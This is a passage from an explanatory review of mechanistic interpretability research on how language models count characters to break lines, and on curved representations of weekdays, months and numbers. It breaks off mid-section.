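The model also has to work out how wide the lines are. At each newline, it counts the characters since the previous newline and stores the result at that token. A family of features there covers the possible widths, just as the ten features cover the character count. Some of the heads that do this counting differ from those that count within a line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the default of attending to the last newline needs some modification when the current token is itself a newline.

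One of these line-width heads also does unrelated work. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found that on ordinary text it connects newlines, the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a distinct cluster for each of these three jobs. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed. An account of a head's role in line breaking can therefore be accurate and still omit much of what the head does.

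Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the width of the longest, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. This step matters for accuracy, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Todd and colleagues found that that model's line breaks were off by an average of 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, more than twice its overall error.

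Evidence from another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, supports the idea that the target length is kept at the end of each line. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model their random-string task, in which the first two strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters. They replaced the activations at the backticks that closed those two strings with activations from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it actually received the shorter strings. Most of the length information that the model uses must therefore be at those closing backticks.

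### Comparing the count with the width

The model compares the character count i with the line width k in attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. Each head computes a query from the current token, which encodes i, and a key from the last newline, which encodes k. The larger their dot product, the more weight the head puts on the newline. A useful boundary head should therefore produce a large dot product when i is slightly smaller than k, whatever the line width.

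Gurnee and colleagues compared the residual stream's probe vectors for each count with those for each width using cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. Equal counts and widths were the most similar, but only at about 0.25. After the vectors were multiplied by a boundary head's query and key matrices, the highest similarity was close to 1, at widths slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

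A boundary head thus rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset. For a simplified version, place the counts from 0 to 149 evenly around a circle, so that each character corresponds to 2.4 degrees, and place the widths on a second circle in the same way. The head's matrices bring the two circles into the same plane and turn the counts forward by 12 degrees, or five characters. The match score is then the cosine of the remaining angle:

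score = cos(2π(k − i − 5)/150)

The score depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and is highest when five remain, so the same matrices work at every line width. The score peaks at a count of 45 for 50-character lines and 75 for 80-character lines.

This peak is very broad. A curve with more ripples can have a sharper one. Suppose that the representation also contains the third harmonic, a wave that goes round three times as the count goes round once. The head has to turn this part by 36 degrees to produce the same shift of five characters. If both waves contribute equally, the score is the average of cos θ and cos 3θ, where θ is the angle in the formula above. For a width of 50, the scores are:

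| Character count i | One wave | Average of two waves | Product i × k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 500 |
| 20 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 2,500 |

The difference grows when the head converts scores into weights, because the conversion uses exponentials. Suppose the head multiplies its scores by 10, and all the other tokens together count as much as one token with a score of 0.7. With two waves, the newline receives 95% of the weight when five characters remain and about 1% when 20 remain. With one wave, it still receives about 75% when 20 remain, so the head would signal the end of the line much too early. The exponentials also suppress the small false matches that ripples create further away.

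The last column shows the dot product if the model stored the count and the width as plain numbers, each along one direction. The product is then i × k, which keeps rising as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end. It can also be the same for lines with very different amounts of space left. A count of 45 in a 50-character line and a count of 30 in a 75-character line both give 2,250, although 5 characters remain in the first line and 45 in the second.

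Gurnee and colleagues argue from this that the count needs several dimensions. Their argument is slightly too strong, because a head could also multiply each number by a constant from elsewhere in the residual stream and compute i − k. That score has no peak, but it depends only on the characters remaining and increases towards the end of the line. The more serious problem with a one-dimensional code is that 150 values are hard to distinguish along a single direction.

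### Why several boundary heads are needed

A peaked score is also ambiguous, because it has the same value on both sides of the peak. In the two-wave example, the score is 0.89 both when 10 characters remain and when none do, so this head's score alone does not determine whether a 10-character word fits. Adding a head that peaks at 15 characters remaining resolves the ambiguity, because its score is 0.89 when 10 characters remain and 0.25 when none do.

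Haiku uses this solution. Gurnee and colleagues found boundary heads in sets of about three, at several layers, with similar offsets in each set. In the set they studied most closely, one head has nearly the same output for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The three heads are sensitive to different ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
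| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, because it is roughly a fixed vector scaled by the head's attention weight on the newline. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions as the number of characters remaining changes, with the values spaced evenly along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the average activations for each number of characters remaining. The count needs more dimensions because it has a much larger range.

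Gurnee and colleagues had predicted the additional heads after finding one boundary head, because they reasoned that it could not produce a curved output by itself. The successful prediction is good evidence for the geometric account, since it could easily have failed.

They also applied the two interventions they had used on the character count to these two dimensions, with similar results. Ablating the dimensions mainly hurt newline prediction, and substituting a different number of characters remaining changed the prediction on the aluminum prompt. Later layers therefore use this estimate, at least on that prompt.

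### Similar heads in other models

Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar set of heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using a different task. They asked the model to write a sentence with a given number of words and a given final word. They then copied in activations from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, and measured whether the model moved to the final word early. Copying had a strong effect up to layer 18 and almost none afterwards, so later tokens must read the length at about that layer.

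Three heads in layer 18, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, account for nearly all the attention output from that position. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third just before the end. In the task with random strings, two of them account for the alignment of position and length, while the third matches positions to somewhat longer targets. The similarities show the same ripples as in Haiku.

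All three heads share one key matrix, a common way to save memory in recent models, so their offsets must differ because each head transforms the current position differently. Dunefsky and colleagues also used the heads' output to search ordinary text for other uses of the mechanism, and found it near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and SHA-256 hashes (always 64 characters). The evidence for these uses is weaker, because the researchers selected interesting examples from the strongest matches and did not intervene on them.

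It is less clear whether heads treat other ordered quantities this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They measured how much each head's query matrix changes the distances between the average activations for different values. A score of zero means the distances keep their proportions. They also checked whether the values stayed in order along the main direction of the transformed averages.

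| Quantity | Highest score in Gemma 2 | Highest score in Qwen3-4B | Order in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code indentation | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 | Mostly preserved |
| Size of a number | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 | Mostly lost |
| Depth of nested brackets | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 | Not reported |

These results suggest that heads transform some ordered quantities in a way that follows their order, and others in a way that has no clear relation to it. But the score is a poor test for the mechanism in Haiku. A pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that rotated one curve perfectly onto another could score zero. Bassi and Tomar also studied one quantity at a time, whereas a boundary head compares two. The low scores in Gemma 2 are therefore weak evidence that it lacks such heads.

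### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary heads provide the number of characters remaining on the line, regardless of the next word. The features they activate, about a third of the way through the model, respond the same way whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum". The model still has to identify the likely next word and break the line if that word is longer than the space left.

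Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about nine-tenths of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages are only moderately curved and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear function can compare the characters remaining with the token's length.

Suppose the activation contains the number of characters remaining, r, along one direction and the length of the next word, w, along a perpendicular direction. A weighted sum can then compute w − r. In the aluminum prompt, the word needs 10 characters and 8 remain, so w − r is 2 and the model should break the line. With "tin", which needs 5 characters including its space and full stop, w − r is −3 and the word fits. A flat boundary separates all the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

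If the model represented the next word's length and the number of characters remaining on the line along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum. A 10-character word with 8 characters remaining would then look the same as an 8-character word with 10 remaining, although only the first requires a newline. The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular for the subtraction to work, but it is least sensitive to noise when they are.

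Gurnee and colleagues took the boundary they had found from the averages in three dimensions and applied it to individual tokens in real text. It separated tokens followed by a newline from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token followed by a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others occur because Haiku predicts a different word from the one in the text.

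The features show the same step in more detail. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is active when the next word would exceed the line width. Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for being near the end of the line. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Gurnee and colleagues call such features break predictors. They also found break suppressors, which are active when the next word just fits and make a newline less likely.

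Some of these features also reduce the scores of long tokens in general. This is useful if the model has guessed the wrong word, because any word that appears on the line must be short enough to fit.

Ideally, the model would base its newline prediction on every possible next word. If it gave "aluminum", which doesn't fit on the line, a probability of 60% and shorter words that do fit a total of 40%, it would predict a newline with a probability of 60%. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, but the two differed too much for this explanation. Haiku seems to rely mainly on the length of the most likely next word. This rule is simpler but can fail when several words of different lengths are plausible.

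The evidence for this last step is less direct than for the earlier ones. The interventions changed the character count and the characters remaining. The flat boundary is a classifier that the researchers built from averages, and it shows that the information is in a convenient form for the decision. The attribution graph shows that features for the next word and for the end of the line feed into the prediction, but it covers only one prompt.

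The number of unused characters on a line remains useful after the newline. If a line ended with 8 unused characters, the next word must have been too long to fit in them. Haiku has a family of features that represent this number and can help it predict the next word. On the aluminum prompt, these features would favour "aluminum" over "tin" at the start of the next line.

### Disrupting the count with misleading characters

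An account of the mechanism should also predict when it fails. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other situations in which the important counting heads are active, and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, "@@" marks the beginning and end of a short header, so it can make sense to start counting from it rather than from the newline.

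The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such purpose, while keeping the line length the same. The heads split their attention between the previous newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long the line looks.

They inserted 180 two-character strings at the same positions to find out whether any odd string would have this effect. Half of the strings repeated a single character. With the original prompt, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this probability moderately and left the newline as the most likely token. A few reduced it substantially, and most of these are common in code or as separators, including two backticks, two closing braces and two vertical bars. Repeating a character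 made no clear difference.

Strings that drew more attention away from the usual tokens also tended to have a larger effect on the newline. This correlation supports the proposed mechanism, but code symbols may also indicate that the text is no longer ordinary prose, which could change the model's line-break predictions in other ways. Inserting the symbols while holding the heads' attention at its original values could separate the two explanations.

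The boundary heads respond only when the character count is close to the line width, which could explain why a wrong width makes the model miss a newline rather than add one early. Suppose a head started counting at "@@" and measured a 50-character line as only 30 characters wide. At a count of 42, the current line would appear to be far past its limit, but the two-wave score from the earlier example would fall from 0.96 to 0.11, so the head would give almost no signal.

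Another test more specifically supports the idea that "@@" moves the starting point of the count. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer, regardless of the order of the options. But when the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model said the other text was shorter. We would expect this if the model measured the altered text from the "@@" onwards, but not if code symbols just confused it in general.

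## What the line-break study does and does not show

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is relevant to all three claims about linear representation. A linear probe can read the count, but the count does not lie along a single direction, which is evidence against the claim that every feature does. A list of active directions can still describe the count and much of what the model does with it, which supports the third claim, the one that matters most for reverse-engineering.

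### One variable, several directions

The best evidence against a single direction comes from the boundary heads. Their weights match the count to the line width by rotating one curve onto another, and a rotation needs at least two dimensions. The substitution experiment is less decisive because Gurnee and colleagues did not try changing the count along only one direction, so it is unclear how much of the effect that would have produced.

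In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction might capture much of the count. Todd and colleagues found that two of the three leading components of the count rotate as the line gets longer, while the third rises almost steadily. They ablated all three together, so their result does not show which of them the model needs for line breaking. Changing the count along the third component alone, and then only in the plane where the other two rotate, would help to settle this.

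A defender of single directions could also deny that the count is a feature, and say that the real features are the ten crosscoder features, each with its own direction and range of counts. The study does not rule this out. But the hypothesis would lose much of its appeal, because researchers could no longer expect to find a direction for a variable they had thought of. Some features would instead be properties like "between 35 and 55 characters into the line", which no one would have listed in advance.

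### What remains linear

The study does not refute linear structure in Olah's wider sense, in which features may have several dimensions as long as they add and scale. The curve lies in a flat subspace and is formed by adding the outputs of several heads. The boundary heads transform it with matrices, and a weighted sum is enough to compare the space left with the length of the next word. Some steps are non-linear, such as converting attention scores into weights, but the hypothesis has always allowed for such steps.

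Olah wrote in a 2024 note for Anthropic that most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if features have several dimensions but still add and scale. If features do not add and scale, researchers would have to reopen basic questions, including how to think about a model's weights.

The evidence for adding is better than the evidence for scaling. Removing the count subspace does little harm to predictions other than newlines, as one would expect if the count were added to everything else in the activation. For scaling, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of an activation's projection onto the count subspace as the model's confidence in its count. This is plausible if the model represents an uncertain count as the average of the points for all the possible counts. Suppose the counts from 0 to 149 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. An exact count then gives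 a vector of length 1. If all counts within 25 characters of the best guess are equally likely, their points extend 60 degrees to either side of it, and their average has length 0.83. However, they did not study how the model handles uncertainty, so this remains an interpretation.

Line width complicates the description of these activations as a single curve. Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, wrapped web text to 28 widths and averaged the layer 4 activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B for every combination of position and width. They treated the averages, about 2,300 per model, as points on a surface and tested whether their boundary-detection methods would find its edges. The methods gave higher scores at the starts and ends of lines and at the smallest and largest widths, where the surface's edges should be. If width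 made no difference to the activations, the end of a 50-character line would lie in the middle of a single curve rather than at an edge. Part of the effect could come from the text itself, since the last token on a line always ends a word and other tokens often do not.

A surface can come from adding two vectors, one for the count and one for the width. The curve for 80-character lines would then be a shifted, longer copy of the curve for 50-character lines. If the width instead changes the curve's shape, count and width form a joint feature with two variables. Hickok and colleagues did not test which is correct, and Haiku's features that respond to the same counts at different widths are consistent with both.

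### Two descriptions of the same computation

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as equivalent descriptions of the count, each complete apart from reconstruction error.

The equivalence extends to what the heads do. Suppose ten features with directions d₁ to d₁₀ represent the count with strengths u₁ to u₁₀, and ten features with directions e₁ to e₁₀ represent the line width with strengths v₁ to v₁₀. If Q and K are a boundary head's query and key matrices, its score is the sum, over all pairs of a count feature i and a width feature j, of

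uᵢ × vⱼ × Tᵢⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ = (Qdᵢ) · (Keⱼ).

T is a table of 100 virtual weights that depends only on the model. Because Q and K act linearly, the table gives exactly the same score as rotating the activations rebuilt from the features and taking their dot product. The two descriptions can differ only where the features fail to rebuild the activation. Even the ripples in the curve appear among the features, as interference between overlapping directions.

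The feature description takes more effort to understand, however, and Gurnee and colleagues call this extra effort a "complexity tax". In the example, three boundary heads have 100 virtual weights each. Only about two count features and two width features are active at once, so an attribution graph for one prompt involves about four of each head's weights. The curve description replaces all these weights with one fact per head, which is how many characters ahead it shifts the count. Someone could discover this from the full table of weights, where the large entries would lie along a shifted diagonal, but only after putting the features in the right order. The extra effort would grow if larger dictionaries divided the curve more finely.

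The feature description's extra complexity doesn't make it false, and Gurnee and colleagues consider any true and understandable description a considerable success. But the simpler, geometric description was more productive. It led them to predict the additional boundary heads, and it explains why the same head works at every line width, which the table only records.

A curve can describe less of the model than features can. Researchers can use one only for a variable they can name and measure, and Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone to explain how the model chooses the next word. They suggest that hierarchies of features or large-scale patterns in the weights might reduce the extra complexity of a feature-based description where no curve is available. The line-break study doesn't test this or show how much extra complexity there would be for a whole model.

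### How the researchers found the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without features, partly to test whether features were useful at all. They trained probes and swapped activations between prompts, but made little progress. They had not thought to separate the character count from the line width, and probed for mixtures of the two. They also did not expect the model to represent the width only at newlines. Their first probes were linear and one-dimensional, which suited the problem poorly because the model represents these quantities in several dimensions.

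An attribution graph led the researchers to the mechanism by showing that information from the previous newline influenced the prediction. When they traced the attention behind this influence, the most important feature at the newline represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important one at the current token represented a character count of 35 to 50. Several counting features were often active at once with different strengths, so the researchers suspected that the features reflected an underlying continuous curve.

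The features were also confusing at first, because the researchers saw dozens related to newlines or wrapped text and could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. For example, the features for the number of unused characters on the previous line are easy to mistake for general newline features. The features' roles became clear only on synthetic text with known character counts and line widths. The curve depends on known counts even more directly, because each of its 150 points is an average over tokens with a known count. Gurnee and colleagues describe their success as "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and call for methods that find such structures automatically.

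Both sides of the argument about method can therefore cite this study. The researchers used the features to work out which variables to look for, then used labelled text to identify and test them. Later researchers found the curve in open models using probes and principal component analysis, but they already knew what to measure. Line breaking is also unusually easy to label, whereas no short program can compute how sincere a speaker is. One team's recollection of one project is limited evidence about which method generally works better, but it does show that unlabelled features can lead researchers to variables they had overlooked.

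### What the study leaves unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues list several parts of the behaviour that they did not explain:

- how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width, and what it does when a document has lines of varying width
- how it allows for uncertainty in its own count
- how it deals with words of several tokens, or with several plausible next words of different lengths
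- special cases such as footnotes in LaTeX and links in Markdown, where the source text contains formatting commands

Words split into several tokens are a problem for the last step of the mechanism. The flat boundary that separates newlines from other tokens uses the length of the next token. Suppose 8 characters remain on the line and the next word has 12, split into tokens of 5 and 7. The first token fits but the word does not, so the model must estimate the whole word's length. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues accept that the flat boundary is only part of the explanation.

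The study doesn't give a geometric explanation of how the model chooses the word. To break the line before "aluminum", the model first has to identify the metal with atomic number 13. The attribution graph represents this step as features that activate other features on one prompt. The study therefore explains the arithmetic in line breaking in much more detail than the knowledge that the arithmetic depends on.

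These gaps make it difficult to say how much of the behaviour the study explains. The study measures the accuracy of individual steps, but these measurements do not combine into a total. A more demanding test would replace all the components involved with their simplified versions and check whether the model still broke lines in the same places.

### Repetitions on open models

Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have had to look for the mechanism in other models. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), a January draft without written findings, includes a plot for Llama-3.1-8B. A month later, Sinii and Nikita Balagansky published T-Tech's comparison of seven models. Other groups have since reproduced more of Anthropic's account, but not all of it.

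| Part of the account | Where it recurs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The count lies on a curve | Eight models, least clearly in GPT-2 | Average activations (T-Tech, Hickok and colleagues) |
| Features cover ranges of the count | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and, less cleanly, GPT-2 | Average feature strengths (T-Tech) |
| Line breaking needs the count subspace | Llama-3.1-8B | Ablation (Todd and colleagues) |
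| Heads match position to target length | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in other tasks | Similarity of queries and keys (Dunefsky and colleagues) |
| Early heads build the count from token lengths | Not tested in these studies | |
| A flat boundary decides whether the next word fits | Not tested in these studies | |

The curve is the most widely replicated result, although it is usually simpler than Haiku's and clearest at a later layer. In T-Tech's models, the components after the third were less orderly than Haiku's. They may still matter. In a note for Anthropic, Olah warns that apparent noise in the smaller components can be essential to keeping values the right distance apart.

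Because T-Tech used a single line width, its probes cannot show whether the model represents the number of characters already on the line or the number remaining. If every line is 150 characters wide, the two numbers always add up to 150, so a probe that predicts one predicts the other equally well. Hickok and colleagues avoided this problem by using 28 widths, so that the same count occurs with different amounts of space left.

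T-Tech also reports that the curve turns clockwise in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 but anticlockwise in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The direction is arbitrary, because principal component analysis does not fix the sign of each component, and reversing one sign reverses the turn. The consistency of the turn is more informative. The curve turns in the same direction in 99% of steps from one count to the next in Llama, 98% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and only 58% in GPT-2.

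To test whether sparse autoencoder features capture the curve, T-Tech projected the average activations onto the span of the selected features (all possible combinations of their directions). The projected curve closely matched the original in Llama and Gemma, but less closely in GPT-2. This is an easier test than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual strengths. A projection can use any amount of each direction, including negative amounts, so it could succeed even if the actual strengths gave a poor reconstruction.

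T-Tech found that the published labels for these features often sounded plausible but missed that the features track position in the line. One Llama feature, for example, is most active about 62 characters into the line, and one Gemma feature peaks at about 69. Such labels usually come from a language model that reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description. The labels may still be right about the rest of a feature's activity, since T-Tech selected the features for how strongly they varied with position in wrapped text. But a researcher who searched the labels for a character counter could easily have overlooked these features. Gurnee and colleagues similarly could not identify their features by reading examples.

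The curve in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct may represent something more general than a character count. Dunefsky and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Haiku study, compared the countdown heads' keys for random strings, DNA sequences and requests to write a sentence of a given number of words. They matched each length in one task to the length in another task with the most similar key, and the matched lengths were nearly proportional, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97. The model seems to use similar codes for lengths in different units, with a fixed conversion rate between them. If Haiku does the same, its curve represents something more general than line width, which tests on wrapped text alone would not have revealed.

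Claims that the same geometry recurs for other quantities need more caution. Bassi and Tomar report curves for bracket nesting depth and table columns that are similar to Haiku's. But in both cases, one component accounts for over 90% of the variance in the averages, while in Haiku it takes six components to account for 95%. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only the average for depth 0 is clearly different. This looks more like a signal for being inside brackets than a count of open brackets.

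## Other quantities that one direction does not capture

Researchers have found that models represent several other quantities along curves like the one for Haiku's character count. Most of these curves lie in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, so they are compatible with linear features in Olah's wider sense. Some small recurrent networks depart further from linearity because they store information in the length of a vector rather than its direction. The Othello model only appeared to depart from linearity.

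### Weekdays and months as circles

A feature that seems to have two dimensions may really be two simpler features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, gives a test for this. It counts a two-dimensional feature as reducible if one of two conditions holds after some rotation and shift of the axes:

- The two coordinates are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
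- Some of the points lie on a line and the rest lie off it, so the feature combines two that never occur together. Breeds of dog that each have their own perpendicular direction would be a similar case in more dimensions.

A circle meets neither condition. If the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, and no rotation removes this dependence. A straight line also crosses a circle at no more than two points.

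Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores. One is the amount of information the two coordinates share, at the rotation that minimizes it. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. They scored 1,000 groups of similar sparse autoencoder directions from GPT-2. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. They found few other interpretable groups, and do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

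These scores are purely statistical, so Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

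The researchers then changed the activation at the starting day or month in Mistral and Llama. They moved its point on the circle to the position for another value and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other value. The circle alone is therefore enough to convey the starting day or month to later layers.

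However, the circular arrangement of the days does not show how the model adds two days to Monday. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead of rotating the circle by two sevenths of a turn. To find the month six months after August, for example, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The MLP of layer 18 combines the starting month and the number of months at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. They identified a small subspace that holds the result after layer 18 and copied its contents from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model then usually wrote the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100, and never wrote a month. For questions with the answer March, it wrote 3 if the count stayed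 within the year and 15 if it went past the end of the year. The model had often computed the right sum even when it got the month wrong.

The two studies are compatible, because Engels and colleagues changed the token that names the starting day, while the addition happens at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle identifies the day, but the model does the arithmetic in another form. Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks therefore now looks too strong, at least for this model. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

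### Numbers as a set of circles

The numbers in this calculation also have a curved representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a approximately as a sum of fixed vectors, multiplied by

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term moves the activation along a line as a increases. The others move it around circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. With only one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the general form a helix.

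To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem such as 30 + 8 and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of another number. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. For comparison, they copied in the other number's whole activation, or only its nine leading principal components, because the helix also has nine terms.

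| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses, and more than the principal components do. On three of the other tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in ways the helix does not capture.

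Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The sum is 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, or 4, the last digit of 14. To obtain this position from the coordinates of 6 and 8, the model has to multiply them, since

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

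No weighted sum of the coordinates gives this result. A list of the active directions can therefore record both numbers exactly without showing how the model adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does the multiplication.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24% when they ablated these neurons, but only to 86% when they ablated all the others in the MLP instead. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream. On questions about weekdays, months and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting value from one sum and the number to add from the other. On plain addition problems, both sums respond to both numbers.

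The neurons fall into separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each group add up to a point on the circle for that period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the AI company behind the study, describes this process as solving small addition problems in parallel. For 6 + 8 = 14, the point is at 0 on the circle with period 2, and at 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. These three positions also fit 4 and 24, but the longer periods rule those out.

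The circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers up to 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the circle with period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14.

The researchers also moved the activation to the position of a chosen number on several circles at once. The answers to all four kinds of question changed as predicted, but only when the circles were ten times their natural size. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. The need for such a large change suggests that the model also gets information about the sum from elsewhere.

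### Distances along a curve

Similar values often have similar activations, but when the activations lie on a curve, the straight-line distance between two of them can be a poor measure of how far apart their values are. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which distance along the curve is a better measure.

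They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value, so a range of years gives a curve with two ends and the days of the year give a loop. They also assume that the cosine similarity between the directions of two nearby values depends only on the distance between the values and decreases as that distance grows.

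The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If two nearby values are a distance d apart and their vectors have a cosine similarity of about 1 − cd², where c is a constant, then the distance between the vectors is about √(2c) × d. Any path along the curve consists of many such short steps, so its length is √(2c) times the distance it covers in the space of values. Modell and colleagues prove this for all paths of finite length.

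The theory assumes that cosine similarity reflects distance for nearby values. The statistics of text, which Karkada and colleagues studied, may explain why this often holds. The theorem does not cover similarity between values far apart. In Haiku, for example, the similarity between two character counts falls and then rises again as the counts get further apart. As evidence for the first assumption, Modell and colleagues found that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in GPT-2 in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

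The theory also suggests why such curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. Suppose a value z lies between 0 and 1. If the activation has a coordinate for z, a later layer can read z with a weighted sum. With another coordinate for z², it can also compute

−(z − c)² = −z² + 2cz − c²,

which is highest when z equals some chosen value c. Higher powers of z allow still more functions. Extra dimensions therefore let later layers do more with the value using only linear operations.

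### Steering along curves

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence its output. Researchers usually do this by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths between activations in Llama-3.1-8B. They used simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation between every pair of answers in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

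When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. On average, steering along straight paths put the probabilities 2.8 times as far from those the model produces without steering as steering along curved paths did. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues found a similar problem in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) when a model predicted numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along a curved path kept the spread about the same.

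These results show that points between the averages can produce sensible outputs, but not that the model normally uses such points. Layer 28 is near the end of the model's 32 layers, where activations translate fairly directly into scores for the next token. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation around the weekday circle at layer 2 of the same model. The output then changed in steps, barely changing near each weekday and changing quickly between them.

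Gupta and colleagues looked for three things that the points between weekdays might represent:

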